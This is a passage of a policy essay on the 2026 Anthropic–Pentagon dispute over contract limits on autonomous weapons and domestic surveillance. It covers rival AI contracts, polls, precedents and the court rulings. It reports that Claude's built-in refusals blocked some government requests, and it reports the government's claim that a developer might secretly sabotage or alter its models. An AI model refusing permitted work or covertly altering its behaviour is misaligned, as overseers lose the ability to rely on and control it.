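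Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and explained publicly that it would not accept policy limits. The Pentagon had a genuine worry about subcontractors, because it might depend on another company's product that contained Claude and was subject to Anthropic's terms. Ball suggests a procurement rule that would keep such terms out of classified AI systems. These steps would have protected the government's authority without the supply-chain risk designation, which he regards as an attack on private property. Judge Rita Lin made a similar point in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

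In Amodei's place, Ball would have kept the technology from the military until Congress had passed protections, and would have said so openly. Ball is worried about company power, and a sale with two exceptions could give a company more of it than a complete refusal would. The refusal takes more away from the army, but the army doesn't build its plans around a model it never receives. With a restricted sale, the army may come to depend on the model and then discover in a crisis that the terms forbid what it needs. Klein replied that some less trustworthy company would have taken the work. Ball answered that for two years no other company had wanted it.

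### How the objection applies to each kind of limit

Luckey's argument is strongest when the company has to interpret its limit during an operation. The need for such interpretation varies a great deal between the methods developers use.

| Kind of limit | Who interprets it during an operation | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Nobody, because the army does not have the model | Little, unless no other supplier can do the job |
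| Terms agreed in advance | The army, with a possible dispute afterwards | Partly, and more if the terms are vague |
| Refusals built into the model | The software | Strongly, unless the army has tested and accepted them |
| Case-by-case approval | The company's staff | Fully |

Refusals built into a model are troubling for democratic control. According to Ball's account on EconTalk, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards in its Pentagon agreement, under which a model might recognise in real time that it was being asked to carry out domestic mass surveillance, and decline. Software would then interpret the rule, and no officer or executive would consider the particular request. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, calls technology "a crude instrument" for controlling moral behaviour because it misses the context. The Pentagon can reduce the problem by testing the model beforehand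 and rejecting a version that refuses too much, but a commander under fire cannot do so when the model unexpectedly refuses.

### The missile question of December 2025

The fiercest argument about case-by-case approval was over how Amodei had answered Michael's question about incoming hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses".

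The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report, gave a slightly different version. In it, a defence official said the meeting was in January, not early December, described the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile, and summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work it out. Klein and Ball both said people in the room denied this. In March, Michael wrote that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would "consider an exception" for a missile attack that would kill millions. Heck, who according to Michael was not at that meeting, swore that Anthropic had never sought a role in approving operations.

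These accounts may differ less than they appear to. If the ban did not yet have a written exception, Amodei could have meant that the two sides should agree on one, and Michael could have understood that he would need permission each time. Nobody has published a recording or minutes, and the number of witnesses Michael cites does not establish which account is right, because they could have misunderstood or remembered correctly.

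If Amodei did propose a call during an attack, Luckey's argument applies fully to him. A company executive would have decided, in minutes and without seeing the intelligence, whether a country could defend itself. A written exception for missile defence removes this problem, because the operators know in advance that they may fire. But a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and that complaint is partly right, because nobody can list every emergency beforehand. SecurityWeek reported that Michael later gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones on its own to protect a base where soldiers are asleep. An officer should not have to ask a supplier at night whether such a laser is a "similar use" to missile defence.

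### Starlink and the Russian fleet

In September 2022, Elon Musk refused an emergency request to activate Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his rocket company SpaceX, near Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Ukraine was sending sea drones that depended on Starlink to attack Russian warships there. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the service had not been active there.

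Musk gave the reason that any developer worried about complicity would give, and he may have been sincere about the danger of nuclear escalation. But he was judging how Russia would respond to losing its ships, and governments have diplomats and intelligence services to advise them on that question. He also decided on one specific attack while it was under way, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could hold him responsible for the result. He said afterwards that he would have activated the service if the US president had ordered it, which amounts to accepting that the decision belonged to a government.

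The Starlink case supports the objection to case-by-case approval, but it applies poorly to Anthropic's contract. SpaceX ran a live network and could turn coverage on or off, whereas Anthropic had delivered a model that it could neither watch nor switch off. Anthropic's spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that neither of the company's two limits related to current operations. The boundary on Starlink's coverage would also have been less harmful if Ukraine's commanders had known about it and could plan around it, instead of discovering it during an attack. In 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on Musk's goodwill.

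### "Fully autonomous" and "mass surveillance" as contract terms

Terms agreed in advance are better only if both sides can tell what the terms mean. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers Michael's laser, although the laser shoots at drones and protects sleeping people. It also covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but not a weapon whose operator approves a new target every three seconds, even if the operator approves everything without looking.

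The definition also leaves unclear when a human must act. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a given area has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but the drone selects the individual tank. Readers could disagree about whether this counts as having a human in the loop. The Internet Governance Project calls the term technically imprecise and holds that no weapon yet decides to kill entirely on its own. That claim also depends on the definition, since a landmine kills without anyone deciding to kill that particular person.

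"Mass surveillance" is harder still to define, because its everyday and legal meanings differ. Ball told Klein that in national security law, surveillance means acquiring private information, which may not include data that is for sale. Even with a broader definition, the parties would need to decide how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass", and how to treat a foreign intelligence database that happens to contain some Americans.

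The negotiators made some progress on this. According to Klein, Michael at one point offered to sign if Anthropic deleted a clause against using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* reports that by 4 March he had restored most of Anthropic's language by removing the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection. A ban on only unlawful collection would have added nothing to existing law. His remaining request was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". On one plausible reading, the original phrase permits an activity only if a law authorises it, while his replacement permits any activity that no law forbids. Where Congress has not legislated, the wording could determine whether a use goes ahead.

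The email supports part of Luckey's case, since much policy can depend on a single preposition. But it also shows that the Pentagon negotiated that policy with a supplier and came close to agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such terms are inherently unacceptable to an elected government.

A clearer contract could meet most of the objection. It might forbid using the model to select and attack people without a human decision about each attack, but expressly allow automatic defence against missiles, shells and drones. It might define mass surveillance by the number of Americans whose records an agency analyses without individual suspicion. It could also provide that the Pentagon's reading applies until a judge or an arbitrator with a security clearance has settled a dispute. The government would then decide what the contract allows during any operation, but officials acting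 in bad faith could use the model in forbidden ways for months before anyone stopped them.

### Whether refusing a contract is a way of governing

Wiblin's main reply to Luckey is that "believe in democracy" can mean either that elected officials should run the government, including the army, or that citizens must do whatever those officials ask, as a state like North Korea demands. Anthropic's refusal conflicted only with the second idea, since the Pentagon could still set its own policy on autonomous weapons, build them and buy models from others. People in a free country generally don't need permission to decline work they think is wrong.

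The reply works better for an engineer who resigns than for a large company, because democracies often limit a company's freedom to turn customers away. American hospitals with emergency departments must examine patients who cannot pay, and telephone companies cannot choose which callers deserve a line. Voters could impose a similar duty on AI developers. But such duties come from laws passed beforehand that apply to every company of the same kind, not from an official who wants better terms. Companies are therefore free to refuse by default, and the legislature may change that within constitutional limits.

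It is also a weaker defence when the customer has nowhere else to go. In February 2026 a Pentagon official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work. Claude was then the main model available on classified networks. A supplier in that position does have some power over policy, whether or not it wants any. It can reduce that power by giving long notice and helping the customer switch, as Anthropic offered to do. (Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, draws the harsher conclusion that a state will not tolerate such a supplier at all.)

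Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. This safeguard is weak, since the successor can cancel the contract or find a more obliging supplier. If the limits did bind the successor, Luckey's objection would apply again, because one official would have used a private agreement to constrain the next elected government. A statute is a better way to bind future officials. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* similarly argues that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should pass new legal restrictions.

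### What the polls asked

Wiblin also appeals to public opinion. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans said that AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25 per cent said that the military should be able to use the tools however it wants (YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026)). The remaining 31 per cent chose neither. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 adult citizens between 6 and 9 March, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 19-point gap.

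Opinion divided sharply by party, with Democrats favouring the companies by 64 per cent to 10 and Republicans favouring the military by 47 per cent to 24. Most of the administration's voters were therefore not asking companies to restrain it.

Other polls with different questions found similar support. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, reported that 53 per cent would let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent would require companies to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that a plurality of 1,541 registered voters supported company limits. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters by Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, 53 per cent said that the government should not be able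 to compel unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 per cent said the same about access to analyse Americans' personal data.

The wording of poll questions seems to affect the answers, particularly among Republicans. In the ITIF survey, whose question named surveillance and autonomous weapons, 43 per cent of Republicans supported company restrictions (ITIF 2026, separate memo), compared with 24 per cent in the YouGov poll. The dispute had also become more partisan by March, so wording may not explain the whole difference. ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) instead reports support for limits on the uses themselves, which people may want Congress to set but not companies.

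A poll cannot give a company authority. Elections let officials govern for a fixed term, even when their decisions are unpopular. If majority opinion conferred authority, Anthropic would lose it as soon as opinion shifted, and would have to supply autonomous weapons whenever most respondents wanted them. That would be inconsistent with how Amodei described his conscience.

But the YouGov result does show that the public and the government can disagree. Luckey said that military AI should stay "in the hands of the people", as though following the government meant following the people. Ball warns against that assumption. The respondents also said that companies should be *able* to restrict military use, which supports letting them refuse, but they did not say that a company's judgement should override the Pentagon's.

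### Who can overrule a developer

A government that makes a bad decision about autonomous weapons faces elections, courts, legislative hearings and the press. These checks often fail, especially when the decision is secret. A developer faces far fewer of them, and its founders may be almost impossible to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 set up a different structure with a similar result, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

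Ordinary shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to accept a lucrative military contract. This protection may help the company keep a costly promise, but it would help it keep a foolish one equally well. The trustees are a real check on the founders, but neither the public nor the soldiers and civilians affected by a military restriction elect them.

Anthropic's published principles may not apply to the models it supplies to the military. In January 2026 the company released a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. That refusal would arguably matter most in a model used by an army, but Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily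 be trained on the same constitution", and the document itself makes an exception for some specialised models.

Abiri goes somewhat too far when he infers that the constitution does not govern the military's Claude, because the phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open how much of it applies. That uncertainty is still a problem, since outsiders cannot hold a company to rules whose scope they don't know. There may be good reasons to train a military model differently. For example, an analyst who studies coups needs a model that will discuss them. Anthropic could explain such differences publicly without revealing secrets.

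Abiri's deeper complaint is that openness does not make the document legitimate, because even a complete and honest one would record only what the company thinks. In 2023 Anthropic tried a more democratic approach with the Collective Intelligence Project, asking a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans for principles to train a model on. The resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half. Abiri complains that the 2026 document makes no use of this experiment. A similar panel could consider military limits, though a panel of only Americans would leave out most of the people the weapons might be used on.

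The Internet Governance Project draws a different lesson. It wants companies to play a larger part in governing AI because they know their systems and often act before governments do, but only if they are transparent and accountable. A developer that merely declines a use needs little more public accountability than any other seller. But the more it claims to set rules for the military on the public's behalf, the more it must let outsiders see, question and change those rules.

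### When the government is less accountable

The argument so far assumes that the government has a fair claim to speak for its citizens. That claim is strongest when a legislature has openly debated a military use, voted to allow it and given courts and inspectors the means to check it. In that case, a developer may still refuse for reasons of conscience, but it cannot say that it is defending democracy against the government. It should also make it easy for the government to buy from someone else.

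Suppose instead that a defence ministry hides a surveillance programme from the committee that oversees it, or continues the programme after the legislature has banned it. The officials demanding the developer's help were properly elected or appointed, but they are evading the people entitled to control them. Luckey's fourth step then counts against the officials, and the developer's refusal may help the legislature regain control. However, companies might see evasion wherever they dislike a policy. A court ruling, an inspector's report or a recorded vote would be much better evidence than an executive's suspicion. The Pentagon's purchases of Americans' data in 2026 fell between the two cases, because Congress knew about them and had failed to agree on a ban.

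The objection does not apply to autocracies. Their rulers may have legal power over the army, but voters cannot remove them, so a developer that refuses them does not undermine democratic government. The developer's home government may still restrict sales through export controls and sanctions. Where it has not, hardly anyone thinks a company must sell targeting software to a dictator until elected officials tell it to stop. This shows that people already expect suppliers to use their own judgement about military customers.

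An invaded ally is the hardest case for a developer. Ukraine in 2022 had an elected president and was fighting for its survival, so its requests were urgent and had democratic backing. Its voters had no authority over an American company, but a refusal could still harm innocent people by leaving them less protected. Refusing to support one attack in the middle of a war, as Musk did, also affects the foreign policy of the company's own country. A developer would do better to agree its limits with both governments before the ally comes to depend on the product. If an unforeseen request arrives during the fighting, the developer's home government should decide whether the risk of escalation is worth taking, and the developer should decide only whether to take part.

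## Whether a refusal changes anything

If a developer refuses to take part in a military use, another supplier may step in, so the use goes ahead anyway. The state may also punish the refusal so heavily that the developer gives in, or that no other company dares to do the same. Either outcome would weaken any argument for restrictions based on their results, but would not affect the moral argument about complicity.

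### Who took over Project Maven

The Pentagon continued Project Maven after Google let its contract run out in March 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of intelligence work, took over much of the project that year, and the defense company Anduril joined too. Maven grew into a system that shows drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers choose targets. Google's first contract was reportedly worth about $9 million. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

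Google's withdrawal did not stop Project Maven. It may have slowed the work for a while, but nobody can know how fast the project would have moved if Google had stayed. The lasting effect was on Google, which adopted its AI principles as a result and kept the weapons pledge in them until 2025. The Pentagon got a supplier whose staff were much less likely to object.

By 2026, according to press reports, Claude was one of the models used in Palantir's Maven system. Anthropic, with its two restrictions, had joined a programme that Google's employees had objected to working on.

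### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's rivals moved faster than Google's had. Days before Hegseth's deadline, xAI agreed to supply its Grok models for classified work on "all lawful use" terms and announced no exceptions.

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February and then published extracts. The contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had refused. It forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's ban applied regardless of those requirements. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after a review, so OpenAI's clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules.

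The first version's surveillance terms required the Pentagon to obey the Fourth Amendment and a list of existing laws and orders. Many users and employees criticised this, and on 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. This is a real developer restriction, because agencies consider such purchases lawful. But the word "intentionally" could allow an agency to treat Americans' records as a by-product of some other search, and the clause still refers to existing law, which is what the argument was about.

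OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It kept the models on cloud servers with its own filters and had employees with security clearances help oversee the models. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot run on board a drone, although it could still send orders to one over a working data link. OpenAI maintained that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. In an internal memo that the press attributed to Amodei, and that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Each company was defending its own contract. OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker, but if its filters work as it described them, it can stop some forbidden uses that Anthropic could not have seen.

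Google followed in April with an agreement that also allows any lawful use.

| Developer | Weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused terms) | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No mass domestic surveillance | Contract only |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Contract, filters, cloud-only use |
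| Google | "Not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | "Not intended for" domestic mass surveillance | Nothing binding on the Pentagon |
| xAI | No announced exception | No announced exception | None announced |

The Pentagon found willing suppliers almost at once, as the replacement objection predicts, but Anthropic's refusal still seems to have affected the terms. OpenAI had to explain its contract to a public that had just heard why Anthropic turned one down, and within days it asked for and got a stricter surveillance clause. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. This seems very unlikely to have happened if Anthropic had quietly signed, though pressure from employees may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

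### How long the Pentagon kept Claude

Signing a new supplier is quicker than replacing an old one. President Trump allowed six months for the change, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The district court suspended part of this programme on 26 March but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

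The Pentagon was apparently in no hurry to stop using Anthropic's tools. In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. In its judgment of 27 August, the court still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". The Pentagon therefore seems to have relied on Anthropic for about six months after Pentagon leaders declared the company a danger, and it is unclear when the last copy went out of service.

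During that time, Anthropic's old terms presumably still covered the copies of Claude it had supplied under them. A department that needs months to replace a model cannot easily avoid the model's restrictions in the meantime, but it can give the forbidden work to another developer's model as soon as one is ready.

### What a refusal can achieve

A refusal can reduce harm by delaying a use, by leaving the government with a substitute that does less, or by changing the rules that later suppliers have to accept. It can also increase harm if the substitute makes more mistakes.

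Suppose an agency plans to run a surveillance programme for 24 months, and with the best available model the programme would wrongly flag 1,000 people a month. If the developer supplies the model, the total is 24,000. The table gives the totals if the developer refuses. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| What happens after the refusal | People wrongly flagged in 24 months |
|---|---|
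| A rival supplies an equally good model at once | 24,000 |
| An equally good model arrives six months late | 18,000 |
| It arrives six months late and can process a fifth fewer people | 14,400 |
| It arrives six months late and makes 20% more mistakes | 21,600 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the dispute leads to a ban after the first year | 20,160 |
| It arrives six months late and makes 50% more mistakes | 27,000 |

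If refusal delays the system by *d* months out of 24 and the substitute's error rate is higher by a fraction *e*, the total number of mistakes is (24 − *d*) × 1,000 × (1 + *e*). With a six-month delay, refusal does good as long as the substitute's error rate is less than a third higher. With a one-month delay, that limit falls to about 4 per cent, so a developer may do harm by leaving if its rivals are ready to replace it and their systems are slightly worse.

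The table's row for a possible ban adds only 1,440 prevented wrongful flags in the second year, because a ban would prevent 14,400 but has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Over a longer period, or across many agencies, the same chance could easily outweigh everything else in the table. The possibility of a ban is probably the best hope for a company that refuses when rivals are ready. It is also the hardest effect to estimate, since a public fight can lead a government to harden its position instead.

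The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden, so any benefit of the company's refusal may come mainly in the future.

### Drug makers and the death penalty

The closest precedent for a company restricting something a state may lawfully do comes from American executions. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. Hospira had planned to move production to Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions, which the company could not give. States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. That July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, set up a distribution system that kept the drug from prisons but still let hospitals buy it. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, imposed similar controls on its own products, after which no approved manufacturer openly supplied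 drugs for American executions.

These were effectively developer restrictions. The companies went beyond what the law required, objected to one use of a general-purpose product, and enforced the limit mainly through contracts with distributors.

Some states responded by buying pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passing laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Others tried midazolam, a weaker sedative. Oklahoma used it in 2014 on Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after the execution began. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the drug the following year in *Glossip v. Gross*. In January 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas, and in 2025 South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad.

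South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get lethal injection drugs, and resumed only after its legislature promised suppliers secrecy. Executions across the country fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, though juries were also passing fewer death sentences and courts were stopping more executions for other reasons. In 2025 the number rose above 40 again.

The limits had a large effect for some years, but not a clearly permanent one. They also did harm that the companies did not intend, since some prisoners died in worse ways and the public learned less about how they died. An AI developer should expect a determined customer to respond similarly, by switching to a less careful supplier or a cruder method and telling the public less. Downloadable models could fill the same role as the compounding pharmacies, because a contractor can adapt one without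 asking whoever trained it.

The precedent is more encouraging about what a state will tolerate. Officials complained bitterly about the drug makers, and some tried to get round them. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after Alvogen, a manufacturer, accused the state of buying its midazolam by deception. But no government declared Pfizer a threat to the nation. Although elected legislators had authorised the sentences, most people still accepted that a company could decline to help carry them out. Defence ministers may reply that a country can survive a postponed execution more easily than a failed missile defence. This is a serious objection to a ban on defensive systems, but it gives little reason to oppose a ban on profiling citizens.

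### Thompson's prediction

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a state will treat an AI company far less gently than a drug maker. He argued after Hegseth's announcement that Anthropic had misjudged how power works. He starts from Amodei's own comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is anything like that important, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it and reserves the right to refuse its government is an independent centre of power, and no state will tolerate one. He thinks the state will break such a company or take it over unless it accepts a subordinate place.

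Being able to predict what the government did does not justify it. A restaurant owner who refuses to pay a protection racket can expect a fire, but that does not mean the fire is deserved. Showing that the state acted rightly requires a separate argument, such as Luckey's appeal to democracy, that succeeds without relying on the prediction.

The prediction still matters to a developer deciding what to do, because a refusal may make things worse if it leads to the company's destruction and its models pass to people with fewer scruples. But the evidence of 2026 supports only a weak version of the prediction. The Pentagon refused to keep a supplier that insisted on its own terms, but it did not destroy the company. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had called Anthropic an out-of-control company, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Both sides described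 the talks favourably, and the court recorded them as "productive and constructive".

Thompson also overstates the independence of a company that supplies the government but excludes two uses. States tolerate many institutions that can refuse them, including newspapers, churches and courts, and constitutional states accept limits on how they may respond. It was up to judges whether the American government would respect those limits in Anthropic's case.

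### The threat to compel supply

Before punishing Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act's best-known power lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the act to obtain medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

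The act probably would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions had been part of its terms since the Pentagon became a customer. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means matters like price and delivery, and that it was asking for the same Claude with two sentences removed from the contract. Because the prohibitions existed only in the contract, Anthropic could have complied without building anything new. But an order to remove refusals that came from training would have required the company to train another model.

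The government never carried out its threat, so no court has settled these points. But the threat later damaged the government's case. A buyer can badly need a product and distrust the company that makes it, so Amodei was not quite right to call it contradictory to describe Claude as both indispensable and dangerous. But the government later said that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own models, and nobody who believed that would want to force the company to keep supplying them.

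A government has reason to compel a supplier it cannot replace, but excluding one is practical only if others are available. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, xAI and later Google were willing to take its place.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that share much of their wording but differ in whom they cover. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, in 2010, and added the newer one, section 4713 of the procurement laws, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

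| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency uses |
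| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge struck it down on 27 August | Court upheld it on 25 September |

Under either law, the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under the 2018 law, the agency must normally notify the supplier first, but it may delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires it.

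The government had hardly used these powers before. Lawfare found only one publicly reported case, in September 2025.

The commercial damage began at once. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate.

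### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She was reviewing three government actions: Trump's order that all agencies stop using the company's products, Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do business with it, and the designation under section 3252.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Government lawyers had argued that statements made during a contract negotiation are not protected speech. She disagreed because Anthropic had been talking publicly about the proper limits of military AI, which are a matter of public concern even if a contract also depends on them. Once the company had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove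 that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

In Lin's view, Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" could not explain why the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the posts announcing the punishment, and Michael's memorandum cited its statements to the press as one reason to treat it as a risk. The private negotiations had been polite, and no document mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract permitted. Lin pointed out that if this was the real fear, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it.

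The law gives the government more freedom when it acts as an ordinary customer. It may sometimes drop a contractor over speech that it could not punish in a private citizen. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because customers do not forbid thousands of other companies to deal with a supplier they dislike. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient rule. (At the hearing she asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. He would not give a yes or no answer.)

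Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by taking away its right to compete for federal work without warning it or hearing its side. She saw no urgency that could excuse this. The designation also violated section 3252, which concerns covert acts by adversaries, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would work but had not discussed any. Michael finished the only risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

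On Hegseth's ban on contractors, the government gave up. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it, although he had never withdrawn it.

Anthropic lost one argument outright, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Only the few agencies that had taken no part in the measures escaped liability. More important for future disputes, Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her order does not require the Pentagon to buy or keep Claude, or to accept Anthropic's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised her for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side in the Washington case, still accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline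 its business", so he was not defending everything that Hegseth had announced.

### The decision in Washington

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

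In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had blocked some government requests, and a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

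The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate", which Katsas read to cover any deliberate shaping of a product that might deny the user some function, even without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a website that follows AI disputes, quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions". But the definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic also offered evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon is running it. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely for ever on an old one "trapped in amber".

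Katsas also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply, and on 3 June refused to reverse its decision. Katsas reasoned that any mistake about timing had not harmed Anthropic, because the company had by then made its arguments and lost. He also said Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of taking milder measures, and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor.

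Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she found that the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide whether it also violated free speech.

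Each side has a respectable argument about the text. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it no longer wanted to limit the power to enemies. But a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the rest of the list, and Katsas's reading is very broad. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and some companies sell drones that will not fly near airports. If all of them manipulate their products in the statutory sense, the only remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary, and the majority left that judgement largely to the Secretary.

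### Retaliation or a failed negotiation?

The two courts' rulings on the statutes could differ without contradicting each other, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. But the courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech from much the same events.

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal link between the two. In a passage quoted by Reason, he observed that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. Talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's insults as rhetoric accompanying a complaint about the contract.

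That timeline shows that the Pentagon would not have acted without the refusal, but not that the refusal alone would have been enough. Because Amodei refused in a public statement, the timing can't show whether the publicity also contributed to the punishment. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, since he wrote it to explain the decision and gave both the contract terms and the company's conduct in the press as reasons.

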